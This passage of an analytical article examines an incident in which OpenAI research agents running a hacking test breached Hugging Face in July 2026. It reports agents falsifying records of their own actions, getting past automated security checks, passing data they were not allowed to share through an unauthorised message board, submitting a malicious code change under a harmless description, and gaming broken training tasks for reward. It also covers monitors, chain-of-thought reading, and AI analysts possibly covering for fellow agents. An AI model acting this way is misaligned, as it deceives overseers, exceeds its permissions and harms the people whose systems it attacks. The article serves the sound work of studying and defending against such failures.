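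The agents were equally open about deceiving the grader. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 50% did under looser definitions. Around 7% succeeded in falsifying parts of it, although every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small trial. OpenAI says the logs kept by its graders and monitors were unaffected in the cases it observed. Both groups found little sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, though the agents often tried to get past automated security checks that blocked them.

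The models didn't seem to be trying to falsify their reasoning. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one wrote. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but point out that OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models may never have learned to account for a grader reading it. If so, this is a success for the policy of leaving reasoning out of the reward. In some transcripts the reasoning was a more reliable record than the list of actions. Reasoning may not stay this reliable, because future models' training data will probably include accounts of this incident.

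Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. OpenAI had monitors for it, but had used them mostly on internal coding agents and less on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The estimate is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made it after the event, having improved its search for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same system would raise across all its training and tests. An alert on 9 or 10 July would also have come later than the one on 27 June, which changed nothing. But responders would have learned more from the agents' reasoning. An agent's own statement that it has no permission to attack the company it is attacking is harder to explain away than a report of scanning during a hacking test.

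### Too much to read

Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. In six days they used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. A live monitor would need to read each transcript only once and could look for fewer things, but it would have to cover the tens of thousands of agents that ExploitGym had launched.

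The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often left out the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst reading about this didn't make clear in its report that it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated how worrying it was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

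GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the attack, so the investigators had to consider whether it might cover for its fellow agents. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any. Using a different company's model would have reduced this worry but not the problem of volume. Checking the analysts' work by hand was also difficult, because snippets of reasoning and messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. One agent's transcript couldn't show how its work fitted into a project with hundreds of agents, so Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

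### What training rewarded

To find out where this behaviour came from, OpenAI had a model search the chains of thought from the research model's training. OpenAI found three trends in the runs that contributed to the incident. Cheating became more common. In the part of one run that OpenAI examined for this, agents increasingly probed systems unrelated to their task. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

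One training task shows how this can happen. An agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and it got the reward. If a task is broken, agents that stay within bounds get no reward, so training reinforces whatever the successful agents did. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but can't catch them all in runs of this size.

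This fits the theory of rare strategies, since broken tasks gave the agents a reason to try things they otherwise wouldn't have. The message board probably has a similar origin. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. The research model also trained during the weeks when the earlier board was open. If using that board helped agents earn reward, every week it stayed open made a new board in July more likely.

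This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make misbehaviour by language-model agents more common and more serious. It is weaker evidence that training makes misbehaviour less human. Human intruders also probe systems for a way in, and only the communication between copies looks alien. OpenAI measured how often agents broke the rules but didn't compare their methods with people's. There was also no matching run without broken tasks. The trends rest on OpenAI's analysis alone, because the scope it set for Wijk and colleagues excluded the training.

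### Old techniques and a new kind of attacker

Security companies mostly took the incident as a reason to keep doing what they already recommend. Sophos argues that the fundamentals, such as giving intruders fewer ways in and controlling who can log in to what, still decide the outcome. It calls the incident early evidence that measures which worked against people also work against machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its moves weren't.

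OpenAI draws a more dramatic lesson, that defenders should stop assuming a sophisticated operation needs constant human direction, proceeds in a straight line, or is limited by how much a human team can track and coordinate. Agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor when a defender assesses them one at a time. OpenAI has some interest in presenting the event as a change in security as a whole, since the alternative is to focus on the alarms it missed. But it also says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", so the two sides agree about techniques.

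They differ over how much the pace and the coordination matter, and OpenAI has the stronger argument. The passage Willison quotes from Hugging Face's timeline says that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more serious for defenders, because an attacker can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A company that takes a month to fix a minor security gap may have gone years without a breach because no human intruder had the patience to find the gap. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* makes a similar point. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, but each failure barely set the agents back.

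All those failures also made the attack easier to detect, because anomaly detection can pick up an intruder that makes thousands of failed attempts. The agents' task gave them no reason to hide, and when they did avoid a security check, it was usually because the check was blocking their next step. SANS recommends adding decoys, such as fake logins, because agents can't easily tell them from real ones. This may work for a while, but the testing agent in *Say Shibboleth* recognised nearly all public decoys once its instructions told it what to look for.

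It is also unclear how much credit the defenders deserve for ending the attack. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

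This incident proves that agents can combine an ordinary human intrusion with a form of organisation that people don't use, but a single incident can't show how often that happens. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goal. The usual safeguards were also off, and OpenAI found that its production setup can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. However, another company's agents left offers of help for each other in AISI's test the same month, so this kind of communication isn't limited to one model. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were discovered partly because they crashed a server and broke into a company that said so in public, and a group that drew less attention might not have been discovered.

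OpenAI's remedies could change how easy the next group of agents is to detect. It plans to use reward models throughout reinforcement learning to identify and discourage misaligned behaviour. If these work as intended, agents will misbehave less. But an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its behaviour also has a reason to avoid detection. The agents of July 2026 mostly had no such reason.
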